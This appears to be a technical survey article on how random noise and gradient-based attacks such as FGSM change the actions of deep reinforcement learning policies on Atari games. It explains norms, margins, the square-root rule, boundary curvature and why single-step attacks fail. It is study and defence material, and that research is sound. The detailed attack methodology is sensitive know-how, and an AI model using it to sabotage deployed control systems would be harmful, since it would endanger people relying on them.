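# How random noise and gradient-based perturbations change the actions chosen by deep reinforcement learning policies

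## How a policy chooses an action and how a perturbation is measured

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The trained network, or policy, takes in an observation, such as a video-game screen or a robot's sensor readings, and outputs either an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Such policies play many Atari games better than people do. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that changes to the screen too small for a person to see can make them play badly. Random noise of similar size usually does much less harm. A fair comparison of the two requires knowing how a policy gets from an observation to an action and how the size of a change is measured.

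### From observation to action

Most of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 games, in a set-up that goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013). At each step, the emulator, the program that runs the game, sends the agent a screen image, and the agent picks one of the legal actions. The emulator then updates the game and sends a new image and a reward, which is the change in the score. This repeats until the game ends. One such game is an episode, and its total reward is the return.

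Mnih and colleagues' algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), trains a network to estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The network has one output per action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), so a single pass gives every Q-value. A trained DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same observation always gives the same action. Published scores can still contain some randomness from outside the network, because Mnih and colleagues had the agent take a random action on 5 percent of steps during evaluation.

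Other algorithms learn action probabilities directly. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains a network to output a probability for each action and, separately, a single number for the value of the state. The agent samples its action from these probabilities. The training objective includes a bonus for spread-out probabilities, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one action per state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also trains a policy of this kind. PPO explores by sampling actions from the latest version of its policy, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

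A perturbation can change a sampling agent's behavior gradually. For example, it may lower the probability of the top action from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the ranking of the actions. But a DQN's action stays the same until another action's Q-value exceeds that of the current choice, and then the DQN switches to that action.

The softmax function connects the two kinds of agent. It turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

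P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T)

Here s is the state, the sum runs over all actions b, and T is a setting called the temperature. The probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, while lowering it concentrates them on the actions with the highest Q-values. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) treats the DQN's rule of always taking the highest Q-value as the case T = 0.

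The choice of T can greatly change the softmax probabilities. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained new networks to copy DQN agents and found that Q-values in Atari games often differ very little between actions, because a single action in a fast game seldom changes the long-run score. They chose T = 0.01. For four actions with Q-values of 2.00, 1.98, 1.95 and 1.90, the softmax gives probabilities of 26.1, 25.6, 24.8 and 23.6 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.01 it gives 87.6, 11.8, 0.6 and less than 0.01 percent. A DQN with these Q-values always takes the first action.

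Huang and colleagues applied a softmax with T = 1 to their DQN agents only to compute perturbations, because their method needs a gradient and a rule that puts all its weight on one action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. During play, the agents still took the action with the highest Q-value, so a DQN's softmax probabilities describe the network's scores, not the chance that the agent chooses each action.

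For a deterministic agent, "the probability of the best action" has to mean a frequency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) counts over states, computing the probability of an action as the share of states in an episode in which the agent takes it. Another way is to hold one state fixed, draw the noise a thousand times and count the draws that leave the action unchanged. The two methods measure different things. If noise always flips the action in one state out of ten and never in the other nine, the action is unchanged in 90 percent of states, but in either 0 or 100 percent of draws, depending on which state is held fixed.

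### Best action, worst action and margin

The best action, a*, is the one the unperturbed policy ranks highest, and the runner-up is the one it ranks second. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value in the true state, following Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues' *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A3C has no separate Q-value for each action, so Lin, Hong and colleagues use the least probable action instead in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017).

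The margin is the difference in score between the best action and another action. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) call the margin to the second-best action the action gap, and show that when it is small, a small error in the Q-values can make the wrong action score highest. A small gap also makes it easier for a perturbation of the observation to change the chosen action. In the example above, the margin is 0.02 to the second-best action and 0.10 to the worst, so a shift in the scores that changes the chosen action may be far too small to make the policy choose the worst one. Margins from different games are hard to compare because Q-values have no fixed scale.

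For some networks, the margin guarantees that small perturbations won't change the action. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses networks in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any single input number. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the best action's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so a margin of 2ε or more keeps the action the same. An ordinary DQN doesn't guarantee this limit. Its outputs may change sharply when the input moves in one direction and barely change when it moves in another, so the margin alone doesn't show how large a perturbation is needed to change the action.

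A perturbation that changes the policy's top action does not always hurt the agent, because that action is only the network's own estimate of the best one. In image classification, each input has a correct label, but as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent which action is right, and it learns only from rewards. Huang and colleagues have to assume that the policy performs well before treating its top action as optimal. Where that assumption fails, a perturbation might even improve play.

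The harm from a changed action also depends on when it happens. Lin and colleagues give an example from Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. When the agent needed to move up to reach the ball, a small perturbation changed its action from "up" to "down" and it missed. At an earlier moment, when the ball was far from the paddle, a perturbation did not reduce the reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes the more general point that when the action gap is small, choosing the wrong action is more likely but does less harm. As long as the Q-values are roughly right, the states in which the action changes most easily are often the ones in which the change matters least, so a high count of changed actions can overstate the damage.

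### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is a change added to the observation before the policy receives it, and it leaves the environment unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS reading. The car acts on the false position, but the error doesn't move the car or any nearby walls. In the paper's formal model, each true state s has a set B(s) of observations that the agent might receive instead. The agent chooses its action from one of these observations, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

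The budget, ε, determines how large that set is. It is stated using a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to a single size. Three norms are common. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one input number. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The standard Atari input consists of the four most recent frames, each 84 by 84 grey pixels, so it contains d = 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Huang and colleagues scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. They set the perturbation budget in each norm to the size of a change of ε in every pixel, which is ε in the l-infinity norm, ε√d = 168ε in l2, and εd = 28,224ε in l1.

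| Perturbation | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up or down by ε | ε | 168ε | 28,224ε |
| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | just under ε | about 97ε | about 14,100ε |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ | about 4.3σ | about 168σ | about 22,500σ |
| One pixel by δ | δ | δ | δ |

For uniform noise, the average squared change per pixel is ε²/3, so the length of the perturbation is close to ε√(28,224/3), or 97ε. Because there are so many pixels, this length hardly varies between draws, and its standard deviation is only about a quarter of ε.

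Comparisons between perturbations with the same ε can mislead because their l2 lengths may differ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of a loss gradient, changes practically every pixel by the full ε and so has an l2 length of 168ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has the same l-infinity budget but only 58 percent of that length. To match the l2 length, an experimenter must either widen the noise to ±1.73ε or add or subtract ε at each pixel with equal probability.

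The choice of norm also changes what a perturbation looks like. At ε = 0.001, the l-infinity budget lets each pixel change by about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding to whole grey levels erases the change. The matching l1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the l1 version of the attack by Huang and colleagues added a fake ball below the real one.

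### With and without a target

A perturbation is targeted if it steers the policy towards one chosen action, and non-targeted otherwise. Random noise is non-targeted because it is not aimed at any outcome. The usual form of FGSM and the plain form of the Carlini–Wagner method are also non-targeted, because they only push the policy away from its best action. The Carlini–Wagner method is an optimisation that searches for the smallest change that alters the action.

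A method's name does not determine which kind of perturbation it produces. Lin and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner method with the least-preferred action as its target. Random draws are no longer plain noise once an attacker selects among them. The simplest attack that Pattanaik and colleagues tried samples noise many times and keeps the draw that leads to the action with the lowest value.

Pattanaik and colleagues also observe that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst. Suppose a policy gives three actions, ordered from best to worst, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a perturbation changes these to 30, 60 and 10. The best action loses half its probability to the second-best, and the worst stays at 10 percent.

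### Four outcomes that can move separately

Studies report the effect of a perturbation as an action-change rate, the probability of the best action, the probability of the worst action, or a loss of return. These measures are easy to confuse.

The action-change rate is the share of states in which the perturbed policy picks a different action from the unperturbed one. The two policies must be compared in the same state, because a few changed actions soon lead the game to different states. Korkmaz therefore also records what the agent would have done without the perturbation in each state of the perturbed episode. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, these hypothetical choices differed a good deal from the agent's choices in a clean episode, so comparing the perturbed episode with a clean one would have mixed the effect on the policy with the effect of visiting new states. For agents that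 sample their actions, one should compare the probabilities themselves or the most probable actions, because two independent draws from probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent differ 54 percent of the time even without a perturbation.

Over any set of states, a deterministic agent's probability of taking the best action is one minus its action-change rate. The action-change rate does not determine the probability of taking the worst action, because an agent can change its action in 80 percent of states without ever taking the worst one.

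Return is the outcome that matters in the end, but it is only loosely linked to the other three. Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest allowed perturbation reduces expected return by at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities in any state, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, the constant is 19,802 times the largest single reward, while the best and worst possible discounted returns differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if no state's probabilities shift by more than about 1 percent, and changing a DQN's action in a single state is a shift of 100 percent.

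To compare losses across games with different scoring, Korkmaz uses a normalised measure, the impact:

Impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − worst-action score)

The clean score comes from an agent that plays without perturbation, and the worst-action score comes from an agent that takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means the perturbed agent scores as well as the clean one, and an impact of 1 means it scores as badly as the worst-action agent. Impact can be slightly negative when the perturbed agent outscores the clean one by chance.

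A perturbation's impact can differ greatly from its effect on individual actions. In the game JamesBond, Korkmaz computed a new perturbation for every state with a relative of the Carlini–Wagner method. These perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different states, and the impact was only 0.098. A single fixed perturbation, applied throughout the episode, kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, and the impact rose to 0.612.

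A perturbation can have an impact near 1 without making the agent take its worst action. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues averaged 20 in 2013, and an agent that pressed buttons at random averaged −20.4. If the worst-action score is −21, a perturbation that reduces the DQN to random play has an impact of 40.4/41, or 0.985. In Pong, it is therefore almost impossible to tell from the score alone whether a perturbation makes the agent's choices random or forces the worst action at every step.

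## Why random noise seldom changes the action when the input is large

Random noise rarely changes an action that depends on many inputs, because its many small effects mostly cancel out. A gradient-based perturbation shifts every input in the direction that lowers the best action's score, so the effects add up. On an Atari screen, noise may have to be over 100 times larger than a gradient-based perturbation to change the action. With an observation of only four numbers, this difference nearly disappears.

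### How far noise moves a margin

Take the best action a* and one competitor b, and let M be the margin between their scores. For a small perturbation δ, the margin changes almost linearly:

M(x + δ) ≈ M(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

Here x is the observation, d is the number of inputs, and w is the gradient of the margin, so wᵢ is the change in the margin per unit change in input i.

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The most damaging perturbation subtracts ε wherever wᵢ is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each change lowers the margin, for a total fall of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this sum to explain why imperceptible changes can mislead an image classifier. With ε fixed, the fall grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

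Random sign noise also changes every input by ε, but each in a random direction. Each input adds +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ to the margin with equal probability, so the average change in the margin is zero. Because these terms are independent, their variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), and the standard deviation of the change is ε‖w‖₂.

The action flips from a* to b if the margin falls by more than M. When many inputs contribute, their sum is close to normally distributed, and the probability of a flip is

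P(flip) ≈ Φ(−M / (ε‖w‖₂))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If M equals one standard deviation of the noise's effect, noise flips the action in 16 percent of draws. At two standard deviations it does so in 2.3 percent, and at three in 0.13 percent. With only one competitor the probability never reaches one half, however strong the noise, because half of all draws widen the margin.

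The smallest budget at which the worst perturbation changes the action is ε* = M/‖w‖₁. Noise of that size changes the action with probability Φ(−‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂), which doesn't depend on the margin M. A small margin makes an agent easier to disturb with either noise or the worst perturbation, but it doesn't change how much larger the noise has to be than the worst perturbation. That depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 if only one input matters and √d if all d inputs matter equally.

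### An Atari screen and an observation of four numbers

An Atari input has d = 28,224 numbers. If the weights wᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation, and the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 0.80 × √28,224, or 134. Noise of the size at which the gradient step just succeeds would have to produce a fall of 134 standard deviations to change the action. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, the probability of this is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰.

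| Size of the sign noise, as a multiple of ε* | Chance that one draw flips the action |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ |
| 10 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 30 | about 4 in a million |
| 58 | 1 percent |
| 134 | 16 percent |

If a gradient step of ε = 0.001 (a quarter of a grey level) changes the action, random noise must have a size of about 0.058 (15 grey levels) to change it in one draw out of 100.

The ratio of 134 depends on the assumption about the weights. A policy that responds only to a ball and two paddles may have large weights on a few pixels and weights near zero elsewhere. If 100 pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is only 10. Noise of size ε* still almost never changes the action, since all 100 signs have to be right, but noise ten times larger changes it in about 16 percent of draws.

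Real image classifiers seem to be closer to the spread-out case. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ also sets the scale for uniform noise, and that it approaches √(2/π) × √d when the weights point in a random direction. They then assumed random weights to estimate the noise size at which 1.5 percent of draws would change the label, and compared this estimate with the size they found by searching on 200 images with VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs. The estimate was accurate, even though they had fitted its one free constant on a much simpler linear classifier of handwritten digits.

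When the observation consists of four equally weighted numbers, such as the sensor readings in a simple control task, ‖w‖₁ is 4 and ‖w‖₂ is 2 in units of one weight, so the ratio is 2. Only one of the 16 possible patterns of plus and minus signs is the worst perturbation, so at the size where the gradient step just succeeds, a single random draw flips the action with probability 1/16, or 6.25 percent. The normal formula gives 2.3 percent, which is too low because four terms are too few for a good approximation.

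Trying several random draws and keeping the most harmful one is far more effective than using a single draw. With four inputs, the chance that 100 draws include the worst pattern is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent, so this method is practically as good as knowing the gradient.

### The square-root rule

In l2 length, the shortest perturbation that closes the margin runs along the gradient and has length M/‖w‖₂. Sign noise has length ε√d, and the standard deviation of its effect equals the margin when ε = M/‖w‖₂. The noise is then √d times as long as the shortest perturbation, or 168 times for an Atari input, regardless of the individual weights.

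Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) turned this into a theorem in *Robustness of classifiers*. Their classifiers choose the class with the highest score, just as a DQN chooses the action with the highest Q-value. For a given input, let r* be the length of the smallest change that alters the choice. Now pick m directions at random and allow any combination of them. Let r_S be the length of the smallest change of this restricted kind that alters the choice. If the scores are linear in the input, then

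√ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r* ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r*

with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. L is the number of classes, δ is a small number that one may choose, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ but not on d.

Pure noise is the case m = 1, where the perturbation can only move forwards or backwards along one random line. The length needed to change the action then grows as √d. The theorem gives only a wide range for this length, from 0.31√d to 33√d times r* at δ = 0.05. A direct calculation for a single competing action with a flat boundary gives a more precise result. Half of all random lines reach the boundary within 1.48√d times the shortest distance, and 90 percent reach it within about 8√d times that distance.

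When m is larger, Fawzi and colleagues call the perturbation semi-random, because the directions are random but an attacker searches among their combinations for the best one. The constants are now close to 1, between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. If m is 1 percent of d, the factor √(d/m) is 10. For an Atari input, searching within 282 random directions therefore cuts the required length from about 168 times the minimum to about 10 times, so a mostly random perturbation can still be dangerous if an attacker optimises the small part that isn't random. Fawzi and colleagues checked the predicted length on four networks trained on digits, small images and photographs, with 1,000 samples for each. With m at 1 percent of d, the average length was 4 to 10 percent above the prediction.

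The rule can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from how often noise causes an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ that causes an error with probability μ. For a linear model, the nearest error lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ = 0.1 and 1 percent of noisy inputs cause an error, that distance is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. By the same calculation, noise that flips an action on an Atari input 1 percent of the time is about 72 times as long as the shortest change that flips it.

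Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several networks trained on two image collections. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1 percent of the time and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, to search for the nearest error. Most images came close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, for which the nearest errors were farther away than predicted. These results suggest that the same nearly flat boundary produces both weak noise effects and strong gradient effects.

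In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per input that a gradient attack needed to succeed on 90 percent of images. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 on one set of pictures and more than 20 on another. The number of inputs grew 39-fold, so the total length of the required perturbation less than tripled, whereas noise with a fixed size per pixel would have become 6.25 times as long. The experiment didn't test noise, and the cause of the trend remains open. Some theorems derive such a trend from high-dimensional geometry alone, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the theorems' bounds become meaningless for real images, which occupy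 too small a part of the input space.

### When the boundary curves

The analysis so far treats the boundary between two actions, the set of observations at which their scores are equal, as flat. This assumption is stronger for noise than for a gradient step, because noise moves the observation much farther. To move it a distance r towards the boundary, a typical random perturbation must have length √d × r, and nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. If the boundary curves with radius R in every direction, it departs from a flat plane by about dr²/(2R) over that distance. For an Atari input, this departure equals r when R is about 14,000 times r. Curvature far too slight to affect a gradient step can therefore affect whether noise changes the action.

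Fawzi and colleagues' condition for non-linear networks has the same dependence on d. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on both sides, taken at the point where the boundary is most sharply bent. For every competitor near enough to matter, they require

κ × r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d)

where r is the distance to the boundary with that competitor. The lower bound of the theorem then shrinks by a factor of 0.875 and the upper bound grows by a factor of 1.45. Corners where three regions meet don't break the condition, because it concerns only the boundary between two classes at a time.

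To satisfy the condition with m at 1 percent of d, the radius must be at least about 650 times the distance. For pure noise on an Atari input, at δ = 0.05, it must be at least about 150 million times the distance. This requirement is far stricter than the rough calculation above, mostly because the constant ζ₂ is loose. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in such large spaces, so they estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices. The estimates met the condition for m as small as 0.1 percent of d. Experiments support the rule well, but nobody has shown that real networks meet the condition for pure noise.

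If the boundary bends strongly towards the input, the square-root rule fails and random perturbations can become much more effective. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share the curved directions. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues averaged the curvature of a small network's boundary over 100 training images and kept the directions in which it bent most sharply towards the images. Random vectors drawn from this small set of directions changed the label of nearly 85 percent of new images, at one fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs to fool most images. Ordinary noise is less effective because it spreads its length over all directions and puts very little into these.

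Noise has even less effect when the boundary bends away from the input. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundary curvature for 50 images in networks that classify small photographs. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image. Curvature was also much smaller in randomly chosen directions than in those that led to nearby errors. If policies have similar boundaries, the flat model would, if anything, overestimate the effect of noise.

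The linear formula may be less reliable for the gradient step. Most modern networks are made of many linear pieces, and Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation relies on a small gradient step staying within a nearly linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the pieces along lines through the input. FGSM directions crossed significantly more pieces than random directions did, which contradicts the assumption in its strict form. The network's output can still change almost linearly across many pieces if the bends between them are small, and the distances that Ford and colleagues measured suggest that it often does. For a real network, ε* and the ratio of 134 are best read as estimates. All of these measurements come from image classifiers, so experiments on policies are needed to show how well they carry over.

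### Which action replaces the best one

When there are several alternative actions, each alternative b has its own margin M_b and gradient w_b. Its boundary lies at a distance of M_b/‖w_b‖₂ from the input, and noise moves the input across it with probability Φ(−M_b/(ε‖w_b‖₂)). This probability falls so steeply with distance that, when changes of action are rare, nearly all of them are to the alternative with the nearest boundary.

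The four Q-values used earlier were 2.00, 1.98, 1.95 and 1.90. If noise shifts each margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the second-best action overtakes the best in 2.3 percent of draws. The third-best action does so in about 3 draws out of 10 million, and the worst in fewer than 1 in 10²³.

The action with the nearest decision boundary isn't always the runner-up. If the runner-up has a margin of 0.02 and a gradient of length 0.5, its boundary is 0.04 away. A third action with a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of length 2 has a boundary only 0.025 away, so noise is more likely to switch the policy to that action. Even the worst action can have the nearest boundary if its score is unusually sensitive to the input. But random noise isn't directed toward low Q-values, and the worst action's large margin usually puts its boundary farther away than the others.

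A non-targeted gradient perturbation often leads to the same competitor as noise. Fawzi and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cauliflower with pure noise, with a semi-random perturbation from 10 directions, and with the smallest change that would alter the label. The network labelled all three results "artichoke", although the perturbations differed greatly in size.

When noise is strong enough to change the actions' scores by much more than the original differences between them, the ranking depends mainly on the noise. In the linear model, if the scores have independent gradients of equal length, each action then scores highest equally often. With four actions, the policy chooses the worst one about a quarter of the time, as it would under random play.

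### Types of noise, and one draw against many

For noise that is independent across inputs and has a mean of zero, the standard deviation of the margin's change is ‖w‖₂ times the standard deviation of the noise on one input. When many inputs contribute, the shape of the distribution hardly matters. Uniform, Gaussian and sign noise with the same standard deviation have the same typical length and flip actions about equally often. They differ when an experimenter gives them the same nominal size s, here as a multiple of ε*:

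| Noise on each input | Standard deviation | Flip chance with 4 equal inputs at s = 1 | s needed for a 1 percent chance with 28,224 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign: +s or −s | s | 6.25 percent | 58 |
| Uniform between −s and s | 0.58s | 0 | 100 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation s | s | 2.3 percent | 58 |

With four inputs, uniform noise at s = 1 has zero probability of changing the action, because all four changes would have to take their most extreme values at once. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. On an Atari input, Gaussian noise with s = 58 changes at least one pixel by roughly 250 times ε*. Measured by the l-infinity norm, it is therefore a much larger perturbation than sign noise with the same standard deviation.

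Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs and kept its total strength fixed. They predicted that the noise needed for a 15 percent chance of a new label would be between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the smallest adversarial change. The prediction was roughly right, although images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise. They suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the parts of the image the classifier uses.

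Noise with a nonzero mean can be more harmful, because part of it no longer cancels. Adding the same amount c to every input moves the margin by c(w₁ + … + w_d). In the example with four equal weights, a shift of −ε in every input is the worst perturbation. With 28,224 normally distributed weights of mean zero, a shift typically moves the margin no more than sign noise of the same size, because positive and negative weights largely cancel. An experimenter can also introduce a shift by accident. If they add sign noise to a black pixel and then cut off values below zero, the pixel either stays black or brightens by ε, so the noise has a mean of ε/2. Atari games with large black areas are prone to this.

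Choosing the most harmful of many noise draws helps much less with a large input than with a small one. The most harmful of 100 draws of sign noise typically lowers the margin by about 2.5 standard deviations. On an Atari input with normally distributed weights, that is 1.9 percent of the reduction from a gradient step of the same size. A million draws raise this only to about 3.6 percent. Noise that changes at every step of a game also provides many draws, but they are applied without selecting the most harmful. If noise had a 1 percent chance of changing the action at each step, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about ten changed actions, mostly in states where another action already scored almost as high as the chosen one.

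## How FGSM lowers the probability of the best action

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the policy's best action less probable. Most of the lost probability goes to actions that were already almost as probable, and the worst action may also become less probable.

### The loss and the step

FGSM comes from image classification, where a loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label. Huang and colleagues put the policy's own best action in place of the label, and *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, describes the same substitution. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this gives

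J(x) = −log π(a* | x)

The loss is zero if the policy is certain of its best action, 0.69 if that action has a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it has a probability of one tenth. FGSM then adds

δ = ε × sign(∇J(x))

Here ∇J(x) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each input, and the sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, or 0 if the slope is zero. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

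For a DQN, Huang and colleagues compute the loss from the softmax of the Q-values, because always choosing the action with the highest Q-value would give FGSM no usable gradient.

They also derive versions of the step for the l2 and l1 norms. Writing g for ∇J(x), the three versions are:

| Norm | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | ε × sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| l2 | ε√d × g / ‖g‖₂ | ε√d × ‖g‖₂ |
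| l1 | Push the pixels with the steepest slopes to their lowest or highest value until the total change is εd | at most εd × the steepest slope |

If the slopes of the loss across an Atari screen's pixels follow a normal distribution, the l2 version is predicted to raise the loss 1.25 times as much as the l-infinity version. At ε = 0.001, the l1 version is predicted to raise it more than four times as much as the l-infinity version, because it changes only the few dozen pixels that affect the loss most. The l1 prediction is less certain, since the loss may not stay linear as a pixel goes from black to white. But it agrees with the experiments, in which the l1 version reduced returns the most at the same ε.

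### Which action takes over

The gradient of the loss shows which competitors the step favours. Let z_b be the score of action b. By the softmax formula,

−log π(a*) = −z_a* + log Σ exp(z_c)

The gradient of the first term is −∇z_a*. The gradient of the second is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by probability, or Σ π(b)∇z_b. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an equivalent formula for image classifiers. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the two parts combine into

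∇J = Σ π(b) × (∇z_b − ∇z_a*)

The term for a* is zero. For every other action, the bracket gives the direction in which that action gains on the best one fastest. FGSM follows a mixture of these directions, weighted by the actions' current probabilities. If the gradients have similar lengths, a second-best action with a probability of 30 percent counts 30 times as much as a worst action with a probability of 1 percent.

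An example with a single input and three actions shows the effect. The input rises by 0.1:

| Action | Score before | Slope | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.0 | −3 | 1.7 | 0.535 | 0.393 |
| Runner-up | 1.8 | +3 | 2.1 | 0.438 | 0.586 |
| Worst | −1.0 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

The gradient of the loss is 0.438 × (3 + 3) + 0.027 × (−2 + 3), or about 2.66. Because the gradient is positive, FGSM increases the input. The runner-up action accounts for 99 percent of the gradient. After the perturbation, the runner-up scores higher than the original best action, so a DQN with these scores would switch to it. An agent that samples its actions would still take the original best action 39 percent of the time.

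The worst action's probability falls from 2.7 to 2.2 percent. The gap between its score and the best action's score shrinks slightly, from 3.0 to 2.9, but the runner-up gains so much more on the best action that the worst action's share of the probability declines. A small step meant to make the worst action more probable would move this input in the opposite direction.

For a DQN, the weights also depend on the softmax temperature. With the four Q-values used earlier (2.00, 1.98, 1.95 and 1.90), a temperature of 1 gives the three competitors 35, 34 and 32 percent of the total weight, so the worst action influences the step nearly as much as the runner-up. At a temperature of 0.01, the runner-up has 95 percent and the worst action 0.03 percent. The worst action therefore has little influence only if the softmax clearly separates the actions. The temperature of 1 that Huang and colleagues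 chose may not do so in games with nearly equal Q-values. Even when the weights are nearly equal, the runner-up has the smallest gap to close and will usually overtake the best action first.

### When a single step fails

The simplest failure is a step that is too small. In the three-action example, the best action and the runner-up tie when the input rises by 0.033. A step of 0.03 reduces the probability of the best action from 53.5 to 49.2 percent, so an agent that samples its actions plays slightly differently, but a DQN still chooses the same action.

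FGSM can also miss a perturbation within its size limit that would change the action, because the effects of two competing actions on the gradient cancel. Suppose a driving policy gives "straight" a probability of 50 percent and "left" and "right" 25 percent each. Raising one input increases the score of "left" and lowers the score of "right" at the same rate, without affecting "straight". The two terms in the gradient add up to zero, so FGSM does not change that input, although a large enough increase would make the car turn left and a large enough decrease would make it turn right.

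Curvature causes a different problem because FGSM measures the slope only at the starting point and then always moves the full distance. For example, if changing one input by δ makes the margin between two actions 0.2 − 6δ + 40δ², the margin is negative and the action changes only when δ is between 0.05 and 0.1. An FGSM step of 0.15 passes over this range to a point where the margin is 0.2 again.

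FGSM can have no gradient to follow when the policy is nearly certain of its action. Every term in the sum contains the probability of a competing action, and a computer rounds very small probabilities to zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a competing action's score is about 104 below the best. At a gap of only about 17, the computed probability of the best action already rounds to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower that action's score.

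Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published image classifier. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, so an attack of 100 gradient steps barely worked. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing which score was highest, and the same attack then measured the classifier's fragility much more accurately. For a DQN, dividing the Q-values by a constant is the same as raising the softmax temperature. This prevents rounding to zero but gives more weight to unlikely actions.

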